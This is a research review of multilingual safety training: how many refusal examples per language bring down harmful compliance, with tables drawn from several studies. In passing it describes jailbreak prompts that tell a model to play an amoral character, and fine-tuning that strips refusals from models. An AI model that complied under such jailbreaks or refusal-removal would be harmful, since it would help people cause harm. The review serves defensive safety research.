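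There is good evidence that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests before safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) looked at models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. In chat models, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along one direction, and this direction controls whether the model refuses. The same separation appears in the pretrained versions, which do not refuse anything, so safety training seems to teach models to use an existing signal for refusal.

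Pretraining experiments also suggest that safety examples draw on what a model already knows about harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that a model that had never seen unsafe text failed to learn how to respond to it. Meta reported with Llama 2 that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. If safety examples had to teach a model what is harmful from scratch, the amount of toxic text in pretraining would probably matter much less, or would make safety training harder.

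The signal also remains after fine-tuning removes most refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples until they complied with most harmful requests. Simple classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and the classifiers may rely partly on vocabulary.

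Guo and colleagues used interventions that avoid that problem. They copied the final-layer activations of a refusing Llama into the broken version at the point where it starts its reply. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. Even starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which contains no information about which requests are harmful, cut harmful compliance in one broken model from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training.

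To explain why one example can stand in for many, Zhang and colleagues compared the changes that different safety examples make to a model's weights. They measured how much the main directions of change from one general refusal overlapped with those from the full set of 256. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 is complete overlap, so further refusals mostly change the weights in the same directions as the first.

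The hypothesis also has support outside safety. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about 550 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score on a school mathematics test to 72.2%, while unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. This is little direct evidence about refusals, but it makes it less surprising that a small number of safety examples could be enough.

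Some of the results above do not fit the idea that safety training simply switches refusal on, because the choice of examples matters. When Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat with a single refusal about malware, it still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.0% after a refusal of a more general request. *DataRx* (2026) tested two ways of selecting 100 safety examples for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On one source of examples, the average harmful-compliance rate was 6.7% after choosing those with the safest reference replies, and 3.2% after choosing those where the model's own reply fell furthest short of the reference.

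Models also seem to need more examples when harm is harder to recognise. The 13 examples in *LIMA* were least effective on requests with implicit malice, and on prompts people had designed to mislead it, Meta's model kept improving even with very large numbers of examples. The most plausible explanation is that a few examples teach a model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, and it learns to refuse the rest more slowly.

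*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 24 European languages and concluded that the hypothesis does not generally hold for models of that size. A small hand-curated dataset in the style of *LIMA* did worse than a large synthetic one. It also did worse than a sample of the synthetic data cut to the same size, so the kind of data explains at least part of the gap. The finding concerns general instruction-following, but it suggests caution about models that learned less in pretraining.

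### What this predicts for a language the model knows poorly

A model can know very little of a language. By automatic detection, Llama 2's pretraining text was 89.7% English and 0.06% Korean, while Swahili and Yoruba each made up less than 0.005%. If safety examples mainly teach a model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, their effect in such a language depends on how much harm the model can recognise in that language.

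Let r be the share of harmful requests in a language that the model recognises as harmful. Once it has learned to refuse everything it recognises, only the remaining share, 1 − r, gets through. Some of the replies to those requests will be too garbled to be harmful. If c is the share that is usable, the floor is roughly

f = (1 − r) · c.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognises 98% of harmful requests in English and 75% in Yoruba, and that its answers are always usable in English but only 80% of the time in Yoruba. The floor is then 2% in English and 20% in Yoruba. Refusing more of the requests it already recognises won't lower the Yoruba floor. The floor would fall only as the model learned to recognise more harmful requests, which might take many varied safety examples or simply more Yoruba text. Better Yoruba could at first increase harmful compliance by raising c, which may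 be why Olmo's harmful compliance rose in Amharic.

The Yoruba rate should initially fall about as fast as the English rate, because the model has the same connection to learn. But if training on English refusals has already taught the model this connection for every language, the Yoruba rate starts near its floor and will fall little further.

The connection could also be partly tied to English. *Lens* (2024), a study of improving models' abilities in other languages, interprets its results to mean that models share most knowledge across languages after pretraining, but later training concentrates on English and ties their behaviour to English formats. If so, the rate of harmful compliance in Yoruba would start high, and a small number of Yoruba examples would reduce it quickly.

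If the explanation is wrong and models learn to refuse one kind of request at a time, a model should learn less from each example in a language it handles poorly. Its harmful compliance rate would then fall more slowly than in English from the first examples, even if it eventually reached the same floor.

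## Multilingual training runs with a known number of examples per language

To test these predictions, researchers would have to vary the number of safety examples in one language, keep the rest of the training the same, and repeat this in several languages. No complete set of such runs has been found so far, but a few studies carry out part of this design. The most useful are a Japanese study that tested two amounts of safety data and a study of seven languages that tested four amounts.

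### Two doses in Japanese

In *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Japanese model, LLM-jp-13B-v2.0, on about 132,000 ordinary instructions in Japanese and English, with and without Japanese safety examples. Annotators wrote each example's sensitive question and reference answer by hand. The first version of the safety set had 762 training examples and the second had 1,464. Because even the larger set was only about 1% of the training data, the researchers also tried copying every safety example 16 times.

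Each model was tested on 336 questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 meant a safety violation, 3 meant a safe but useless reply, and 4 or 5 meant an acceptable one.

| Safety examples | Copies of each | Violations (%) | Acceptable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.5 | 43.6 |
| 762 | 1 | 35.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,464 | 1 | 27.4 | 59.5 |
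| 762 | 16 | 21.8 | 63.0 |
| 1,464 | 16 | 15.3 | 71.9 |

With one copy of each example, the first 762 examples lowered the violation rate by 8.8 points, and the next 702 lowered it by another 8.3. The rate was still falling almost linearly at 1,464 examples, so these results don't show a saturation point. But each rate could be off by about 5 points either way, so the decline could have started to slow without this being visible in the results.

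With 16 copies, the first 762 examples lowered the harmful compliance rate by 22.7 percentage points, and the next 702 lowered it by only 6.5. Fitting the exponential formula from earlier to the three measured rates gives a floor of about 12%, but this estimate is sensitive to measurement error. If the middle rate were 25.5% instead of 21.8%, which is within its margin of error, the estimated floor would be about zero.

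Duplicating the 762 examples, without adding any new questions, lowered violations from 35.7% to 21.8%. The model had evidently not learned all it could from seeing them once among 132,000 other instructions.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from the model becoming less able to answer. Safe but useless replies stayed between about 10% and 15% throughout, and the model's score on a general Japanese test did not drop. *LLM-jp* (2024), an earlier report on the same model family, also found fewer violations and no harm to general ability when the 762 examples were added.

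These results are hard to compare with the English ones for two reasons. Many of the questions call for a careful answer rather than a refusal, so a violation covers more than harmful compliance. The test questions also come from the second version of the dataset, which has slightly different categories of harm, so the larger set may have done better partly because it matched the test more closely.

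The Japanese model needed more safety examples than the 500 to 1,000 that Bianchi and colleagues found were enough in English. But safety examples made up a much larger share of the training data in the English study, and its models saw each one four times. The higher number may have nothing to do with Japanese, which in any case has plenty of text on the web.

### Four doses in seven languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, varied the number of examples in more languages but reported the results in less detail. They used Google Translate to put English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. In each pair, the preferred reply was a refusal the model had written in English, and the other was a bad reply from the source dataset. They then trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100, 200, 300 or 400 pairs in each of the seven languages.

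They compared existing methods such as DPO with their own, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO). The reward gap is a measure of how strongly a model prefers the safe reply y⁺ to the unsafe reply y⁻:

G = (1/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻|x),

where |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. Before training, LLaMA's gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. MPO takes the original model's gap on the English version of a pair and trains the model to match it in the other language, by minimising

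(β · G_target − G_English)².

A second term keeps the model's internal processing of English close to what it was.

Every method showed diminishing returns as the number of training pairs rose from 100 to 400 per language. MPO stayed stable, while the other methods sometimes got worse with the most data. Zhao and colleagues concluded that better training signals help far more than extra examples. Their chart averages each method's results over the tested languages, so it can't show whether Swahili needs more pairs than Chinese.

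Their main results do give separate rates for each language at the smallest amount of training data, 100 pairs per language. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts that LLaMA failed to refuse before and after this training.

| Language | Before | SFT | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
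| Korean | 52.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

After DPO, Korean, Bengali and Swahili account for 86% of the remaining failures. The average could hardly have kept falling unless at least one of these three improved, so its flattening beyond 100 pairs suggests that extra machine-translated pairs did little for them. With the same 100 pairs, Swahili stayed at 37.1% under DPO but fell to 10.8% under MPO, so the flattening doesn't show that the rates had reached a limit set by how well LLaMA knows these languages.

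DPO's apparent failure in Swahili also depends on the test. On AdvBench-X, another set of translated harmful requests, the same training cut Swahili's rate from 48.6% to 18.2%. Both tests count irrelevant replies as failures to refuse, which inflates the rates in languages that a model writes badly.

The same 700 pairs had much less effect on two other models. DPO lowered the average MultiJail rate by 17 points in LLaMA, but by less than 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma had started at only 11%. Qwen started higher, but it failed on 98% of the Swahili prompts both before and after training. Zhao and colleagues say that Qwen often gave unrelated replies to Swahili prompts, so the 98% probably reflects its weak Swahili more than its willingness to help with harm.

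All three models had already received safety training from their developers. We would expect an early plateau if the new pairs mainly extend an existing tendency to refuse to other languages, much as a single example restored it in English. Zhao and colleagues also increased the number of pairs in every language at once, from 700 to 2,800 in total, so each language's rate includes any gain from the pairs in the other six.

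### Fifteen safety examples per language

A much smaller number of training examples had already produced a measurable effect. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced Self-Defence, a method in which a model generates most of its own safety data. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a few English seed examples and used it to generate more. Some examples paired an inappropriate request with an explanation of why it was inappropriate, and others paired an ordinary request with a helpful reply. ChatGPT then translated them all into nine other languages.

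Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT for three epochs on 500 pairs. Each language had 50 pairs, 15 of them (30%) safety examples. They then tested the model on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts they had created for the study, first using the prompts alone and then attaching an English jailbreak (a text telling the model to play an amoral character who never refuses).

Averaged over the nine non-English languages, unsafe replies fell from 10.19% to 3.95% on the plain prompts and from 80.92% to 60.00% with the jailbreak attached. Starting rates on the plain prompts varied widely. ChatGPT had answered 28.3% of them unsafely in Bengali and 18.1% in Thai, but only 2.9% in Italian and 2.2% in Chinese. Half of these unsafe replies were in Bengali or Thai, so we can infer little from the average fall about languages that had very few unsafe replies to begin with.

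Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the training data. If they kept the total at 50 pairs per language, the four shares correspond to the doses in the table. Safe replies are the percentage of MultiJail prompts, 30 per language, that the model answered safely. Usefulness is the average accuracy on two multilingual tests, one of common-sense questions and one of whether one sentence follows from another.

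| Safety share | Safety / ordinary pairs per language | Safe, plain prompts | Safe, with jailbreak | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 50 | 82.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| 30% | 15 / 35 | 93.0 | 34.0 | 41.4 |
| 70% | 35 / 15 | 95.3 | 69.0 | 40.8 |
| 100% | 50 / 0 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

The first 15 safety examples produced about 70% of the total improvement on plain prompts but no improvement on prompts with the jailbreak attached, where gains came only at the higher shares. Testing only plain prompts would have made 15 examples look nearly sufficient.

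Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT replied safely to about 19% of the jailbreak prompts across the ten languages. After fine-tuning on ordinary pairs alone (the 0% row), it replied safely to 37%, and including 15 safety examples made no difference. Much of the headline 20.92-point fall may therefore have come from the fine-tuning itself. The samples are small, but compared with the 0% row, only the result for plain prompts clearly favours Self-Defence.

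Usefulness fell as the safety share rose. Deng and colleagues suggest that the safety replies were too simple, since most just declined and briefly explained why. But raising the safety share also removed ordinary examples that were there to preserve the model's general ability, and the experiment didn't separate these two possible causes.

### The Aya red-teaming study

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used many more training examples in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Native speakers wrote harmful prompts in eight languages and labelled each harm as global, meaning people anywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning it depends on a particular culture. The training experiments used six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

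For each language, the researchers took 100 of these prompts as seeds, half global and half local, and had Command R+ rephrase them into many variants. Two models answered each variant, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 preference pairs in total. The researchers don't give the number per language, but an even split would put it at about 910, or roughly nine pairs per seed.

They fine-tuned an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on a mixture in which these pairs made up 15% of the data. Harmful replies fell from 31.3% to 13.6% after SFT on the preferred answers, a relative fall of 56.6%. After SFT followed by DPO, the rate was 14.2%, which is 54.7% below the original. The table shows the rate in percent for each language, with the relative fall in brackets.

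| Language | Before | SFT | DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2 | 11.5 (69%) | 11.6 (69%) |
| Russian | 28.5 | 12.0 (58%) | 12.0 (58%) |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 12.9 (57%) | 12.6 (58%) |
| Spanish | 33.5 | 15.6 (54%) | 15.1 (55%) |
| French | 31.8 | 15.5 (51%) | 18.4 (42%) |
| Hindi | 26.9 | 14.2 (47%) | 15.5 (43%) |

English improved most and Hindi least under SFT. These rates appear to come from a test that translated the English prompts into the other languages, since their average matches the one the researchers give for that test. The order was different on prompts that native speakers wrote. After SFT and DPO, harmful replies to those prompts fell by 72.4% in Hindi and 79.0% in Arabic but by only 32.1% in French. Whether Hindi responds less than English to about 900 examples therefore depends on the test prompts.

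The final rates of harmful replies are also uncertain. Human annotators who labelled a sample of the replies judged 56.7% harmful for the original model and 25.6% after SFT, compared with 30.8% and 11.2% when GPT-4 was the judge. By either count, the rate fell by more than half.

The number of examples did not determine the outcome on its own. When the researchers used the same prompts but picked one of the two answers at random, 21.0% of replies were still harmful after SFT, compared with 13.6% when they used the answer GPT-4 preferred. With DPO, training on local harms alone reduced harmful replies to 7.6% on local prompts and 8.0% on global ones, compared with 10.6% and 12.9% after training on both local and global harms. If the local runs used only variants of the 50 local seeds, they achieved better results with about half as many safety examples. The researchers don't have a firm explanation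 for this.

### Why the safety share is not the dose

Both of these studies varied the share of safety examples in the training data, and it is tempting to read the results as a dose series. But with n safety examples and g ordinary ones, the share is

s = n / (n + g),

and it can rise because n goes up, because g goes down, or both.

In the Aya study, the 15% mixture had 35,457 examples in total and the 100% mixture had 5,457. These sizes imply that the researchers used the same 5,457 safety pairs in both and left 30,000 ordinary examples out of the second, so any difference between the two results would show the effect of diluting the safety pairs with ordinary examples. The researchers published the rates for the two mixtures as charts and gave one comparison in the text. Choosing the preferred answer instead of a random one lowered harmful replies by 7.4 points in the 15% mixture and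 12.2 in the 100% mixture, so the quality of the answers seems to have mattered more without dilution. The 0% mixture is an imperfect baseline for either because it used 60,000 ordinary examples.

If the total number of training examples in Deng and colleagues' experiment was fixed, each added safety example replaced an ordinary one. Raising the share of safety examples from 30% to 70% would have more than doubled their number and cut the number of ordinary examples by more than half. Safety might have improved because the model was trained on more refusals, or because it was trained on fewer examples of following instructions.

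Suzuki and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the ordinary data fixed. Going from 762 to 1,464 safety examples raised their share of the data from 0.6% to 1.1%, and little else changed besides the number of examples. The runs with 16 copies of each example raised the share to about 8% and 15% with no new examples. This is therefore the only series here that separates the effect of adding distinct examples from the effect of repeating them.

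### Doses tried so far

Other multilingual studies generally train with only one amount of data. Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse while an adversary altered its internal activations to push it towards complying. They trained on six languages in turn and tested three more. The harmful-compliance rate in the six trained languages fell by an average of 75%, from starting rates of at most 5.5%. In Swahili and Amharic, it started at 0.5% or less, as measured by a judge model that the researchers found inaccurate in both languages. Even training with several amounts of data would have revealed little in those two languages, because the rates had so little room to fall.

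*Who Bridges Safety?* and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, both from 2026, varied which languages had safety examples rather than how many each had. They are therefore mainly evidence about spillover, the effect of safety examples in one language on the model's behavior in another. The table lists the multilingual and non-English training runs, except those in *Who Bridges Safety?*, and counts only doses above zero.

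| Study | Model | Languages trained | Safety examples per language | Doses | Can a saturation point be read off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | LLM-jp-13B-v2.0 | Japanese | 762 and 1,464 | 2 | No, violations were still falling |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 100, 200, 300 and 400 | 4 | Only roughly, for the average over languages |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 10 | 15, and probably 35 and 50 | 3 | No, the ordinary data changed too |
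| Aakanksha and colleagues | Aya 23 8B | 6 | About 910 if evenly split | 1 | No |
| Dunca and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 6 | Not stated | 1 | No |
| *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* | Llama-8B with its refusals removed | Up to 12 | 2,889 | 1 | No |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Apertus, Olmo and Llama | Many, with 16 held out | One fixed training set | 1 | No |

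## What examples in other languages contribute

The counts in the last table include only each language's own safety examples. Most of those runs also included refusals in several other languages, and some of what the model learned from them probably transferred. A model trained on 900 Hindi examples and 4,500 examples in five other languages may behave in Hindi as if it had been trained on well over 900 Hindi examples.

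A simple sum shows how much this could matter. Let nᵢ be the number of safety examples in language i, and let wᵢⱼ be the value to language i of one example in language j, where an example in language i itself counts as 1. The effective dose is then

effective dose in i = nᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ · nⱼ,

with the sum running over every other language j. Like the exponential curve, this formula is only an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

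If the weight is 0.1 for every pair and each of twelve languages has 2,889 examples, the other eleven languages add 0.1 × 11 × 2,889, or about 3,178, to each language's own 2,889. The effective dose is then about 6,067. A developer who read that 2,889 examples per language were enough, and then trained on that many in one language alone, would get less than half of that dose.

Under this sum, an extra Czech example adds 1 to the Czech dose and 0.1 to the dose of each of the other eleven languages, or 1.1 across those eleven. If harmful compliance can still fall in those languages, testing only in Czech would miss about half of the benefit.

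*Who Bridges Safety?* contains an analysis from which such weights can be derived. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Let g be the gradient for a set of examples, meaning the direction in which small changes to the parameters affect the loss most. A step on English refusals changes the loss on Swahili refusals by approximately

−η · (g_Swahili · g_English),

where η is the step size and the dot product is large when the two gradients agree. A step on Swahili refusals changes it by −η · (g_Swahili · g_Swahili). The ratio

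w = (g_Swahili · g_English) / (g_Swahili · g_Swahili)

is then the value of an English example to Swahili at that point in training. It can exceed 1 if English examples push harder on the same parameters, and it is negative if they push the other way. The value of a Swahili example to English has a different denominator, so the two weights need not match. Both also change as the model learns, which makes a fixed weight of 0.1 a simplification.

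That analysis compared how harmful and harmless requests affect the internal activity of three models. The difference pointed in a similar direction in English and in every other language examined, and the agreement was generally stronger for languages with more pretraining text. The analysis suggests that a language like Nepali may depend more on its own examples.

### Four mixtures of twelve languages

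*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compared mixtures of languages directly. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages that the researchers class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six that they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The languages in the second group have much less web text than Spanish, but far more than Yoruba or Hausa.

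The researchers had a language model write harmful requests in each language, based on 14 categories of harm and ten styles of manipulation. In a check of 100 preference pairs per language, every refusal was sound, but the reply the model should learn to avoid was dangerous in 96 of the Polish pairs and 57 of the German ones. A model may therefore learn less from the same number of pairs in German than in Polish.

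The researchers started with public versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had already modified to remove refusals. They applied DPO for three epochs with 2,889 pairs per language and tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. Two safety classifiers judged the replies, and GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where they disagreed. The table gives average harmful-compliance rates in percent.

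| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

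In the researchers' figures, balanced training gave the lowest harmful compliance only in the 70B model, though they write that it did so in both models. In the 8B model, balanced training was best in the high-resource languages and worst in the lower-resource ones. Its average harmful compliance over all twelve languages was 3.52%, the highest of the four mixtures, compared with 2.13% for the mixture without English. The balanced 8B model also did worst on RTP-LX, a separate multilingual test of toxic output, and the English-only one did best.

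With a weight of 0.1, the effective dose in a lower-resource language would be 289 examples in the English-only run, 1,733 with the six high-resource languages, 5,778 without English and 6,067 in the balanced run. The 70B model's harmful compliance rate falls with each increase in dose. The 8B model's rate doesn't follow this pattern, and the smallest dose already cut it from 59% to about 3%. Either an English example had a weight well above 0.1 for the 8B model, or a few hundred effective examples were enough. Runs with thousands of examples can't distinguish these possibilities.

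Chance differences between training runs may also be large. The balanced mixture is the mixture without English plus 2,889 English pairs, only 8% of the total. With those pairs included, compliance in the lower-resource languages was higher in the 8B model (5.98%, up from 2.89%) but lower in the 70B model (0.77%, down from 2.86%). It is hard to explain why English refusals would harm one model and help the other. The Polish results are even harder to explain. The 70B model complied with 8.25% of Polish requests after training without English, which included 2,889 Polish pairs, but with only 2.12% after English-only training, which included none. The researchers report one run per mixture, and if a repeat could differ by several points, the order of the 8B mixtures means little.

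The 70B model's largest gaps, in Slovenian and Slovak, are harder to dismiss. After English-only training, it complied with 19.80% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training.

Some of that gain could come from longer training, since the balanced run had about twelve times as many updates. But going from English to the six high-resource languages increased the data sixfold and cut the 70B model's harmful compliance rate in the lower-resource languages by 43%, whereas going from those six to all twelve only doubled the data and cut the rate by 85%. This suggests that examples in a lower-resource language helped that language, although the added data also included examples in the other five. Polish did not improve in this last step, with a rate of 0.10% after training on the high-resource languages alone and 0.55% after training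 on all twelve.

### Refusing in another language

After English-only training, the 8B model answered only 23.4% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and 40.8% of Czech prompts in Czech. The other replies were probably mostly in English. A refusal in English counts as safe, so the model could have low harmful compliance in Slovak without having learned to refuse in Slovak.

The 8B model may also have become less useful after English-only training. The researchers gave each model 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text, and had another model score the answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average fell from 2.05 before training to 1.14 after English-only training and 1.71 after balanced training. The judge might have marked down answers for being in the wrong language, so the scores don't prove a loss of ability, but they do make the 8B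 model's 3.29% less impressive.

Replies in the wrong language can't explain all the differences between the 8B mixtures. The balanced model and the one trained without English both answered about 70% of lower-resource prompts in the right language, yet one complied with harmful requests twice as often as the other.

The 70B model replied in the right language nearly every time, whatever the mixture, so its results are better evidence of whether English examples teach a model to refuse in Slovak or Slovenian. English examples helped a great deal, lowering the average for lower-resource languages from 68.69% to 9.06%, but they left large gaps in some languages.

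### One training language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model on each of the other eleven languages separately, again with 2,889 pairs. The table gives harmful compliance (%) in the training language, in the same language after English-only training, and on average across the eleven languages without examples.

| Training language | In that language | Same language, English-only training | Mean of the other eleven |
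|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 6.2 | 22.0 |

English examples reduced harmful compliance more than a language's own examples did in seven of the eleven languages, including four of the six lower-resource ones. They also transferred to other languages better than examples in any other language did. Lithuanian and Latvian examples transferred worst, but Latvian examples still cut harmful compliance in English from 74.7% to 35.0%.

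These rates give a rough idea of the weights. If harmful compliance falls exponentially from b with no floor, and reaches p_own after n examples in the language itself and p_other after n examples in another language, then

w = ln(b / p_other) / ln(b / p_own).

By this formula, one Latvian example reduced harmful compliance in English as much as about 0.17 English examples did, and one English example reduced it in Latvian as much as about 1.14 Latvian examples did. The Latvian examples' weight in English would be much lower if English had reached its floor long before 2,889 examples. With a floor of 0.94% and k = 200, they had the same effect as only about 155 English examples, a weight of 0.05. Results from a single large number of examples can't show whether 0.05 or 0.17 is the better estimate.

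The researchers conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, citing Polish and Czech, and Spanish and Portuguese. The Spanish and Portuguese results support this, since training on either language left harmful compliance in the other at about 2%. The evidence for Polish and Czech is weaker. Polish examples left Czech at 5.6%, but German examples left it at 2.6% and French ones at 1.9%. Latvian is the closest living relative of Lithuanian, yet Latvian examples left Lithuanian at 18.0%, the second-worst result of any training language. Replies in the wrong language make all these comparisons harder to interpret. The model trained on German answered only 8.4% of Czech prompts in Czech and 17.0% of German prompts in German.

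### Languages with no examples of their own

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on many more languages and tested some that had no safety examples. Their safety prompts come from 2,000 English originals and cover 44 languages, including English. The SFT data contained about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 harmless requests with answers, and 1.85 million general instructions. If the refusals were evenly divided, each language would have about 4,700. Refusals made up 10.5% of the mixture after weighting. The training consisted of one epoch of SFT followed by DPO.

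They then tested the models on the multilingual HarmBench requests, which come from different originals, in the 43 non-English training languages and 16 held-out ones. The table gives average harmful compliance in percent before and after both stages of training.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
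| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Llama's harmful compliance fell almost equally in the training languages and the held-out languages. Apertus and Olmo ended with slightly higher rates in the held-out languages, by 1.2 and 0.5 points. Some African languages still had higher rates than these averages.

Refusals can evidently carry over to a held-out language even when the training data includes none of its close relatives. Llama's harmful compliance fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, which has no close relative in the training data. Several other held-out languages do have close relatives there. Bosnian, for example, is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, so it was not really new to the model.

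An example in another language may still count for much less than one in the language itself. With 208,000 refusals in the training data, a weight of 0.01 would give a held-out language an effective dose of about 2,080 examples. If harmful compliance levels off after several hundred examples, trained and held-out languages would end at similar rates whether the weight was 0.01 or 0.5.

The table also compares different languages, not the same languages with and without examples, so it doesn't directly measure how far harmful compliance in Basque would fall if the training included Basque refusals. At 1.5%, there is little left to gain on this test, so a developer who already had refusals in 44 languages would probably get more from other work. The result is much less useful to someone who has examples only in English and is deciding whether to add Basque ones.

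### English alone, or English with others

The data-strategy experiment in *Who Bridges Safety?* is closer to that decision. The researchers trained two models on English safety examples alone, then on English examples plus translations into other languages. They class only English as high-resource, so the other languages include Chinese and Italian as well as Bengali and Swahili. Both runs updated only parameters that appeared to support refusal in English, which made up less than 1% of each model's parameters.

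For Gemma-2-9B, average harmful compliance on MultiJail fell from 12.32% to 3.87% with safety training examples in English alone, and to 2.29% with examples in the other languages added. English alone therefore accounted for 84% of the total fall. On AdvBench-x, the other test, the rate fell from 3.80% to 1.16% with English alone and to 0.19% with the other languages added.

Qwen3-8B gained much less from English alone. Its rate on MultiJail was 23.39% after English-only training and 8.29% after training with the other languages. The table for this experiment gives a starting rate of 15.17%, which would mean that training on English refusals made the model less safe. But that table may have its two columns swapped, because another table in the same paper gives 28.11% for MultiJail and 14.42% for AdvBench-x. If 28.11% is right, English alone lowered the rate by 4.72 points, about 24% of the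 total fall.

The researchers conclude that English examples contain useful safety knowledge, but that a model cannot reliably apply it in another language without some examples in that language. The Qwen result supports this. However, adding other languages may also have increased the number of examples and training updates, and they do not report the size of the training set. A fairer comparison would be between adding translated examples and adding an equal number of new English ones.

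In a second experiment, the researchers trained Gemma on all the languages except the one they were testing, and repeated this for five languages. The table shows MultiJail rates in percent.

| Held-out language | Before | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.02 | 7.30 |
| Korean | 10.16 | 1.90 |
| Afrikaans | 4.44 | 2.86 |
| Hungarian | 9.21 | 4.44 |
| Nepali | 13.65 | 2.86 |

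Nepali, which the researchers had expected to depend more on its own examples, fell by 79% without any. Bengali fell by only 44%.

Leaving out one language is the most direct way to measure what its examples add to those in the others. In the main experiment, which included Bengali and Korean examples, the harmful compliance rates in those languages ended at 4.13% and 1.59%. Compared with the leave-out results, this suggests that the Bengali examples lowered the rate by about 3 points and the Korean ones by 0.3. These differences are only a rough guide because the same model started at different rates on the same test in the two experiments (20.32% and 13.02% in Bengali). They also measure the effect of all the Bengali examples together, and the first 50 may account for most of the reduction.

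### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies about whether a language needs its own safety examples comes from how many languages were used in training. Training on English examples alone left safety gaps in other languages in RefusEU's 70B model and in Qwen, but training Llama on refusals in 44 languages left almost no gaps in the held-out languages. Both results are possible if each example from another language helps a little and the effects add up.

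Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU. It gave almost no unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts in nine languages other than English, eight of which are not in RefusEU. This result fits the same explanation, although Llama had complied with only 3.3% of the prompts before that training.

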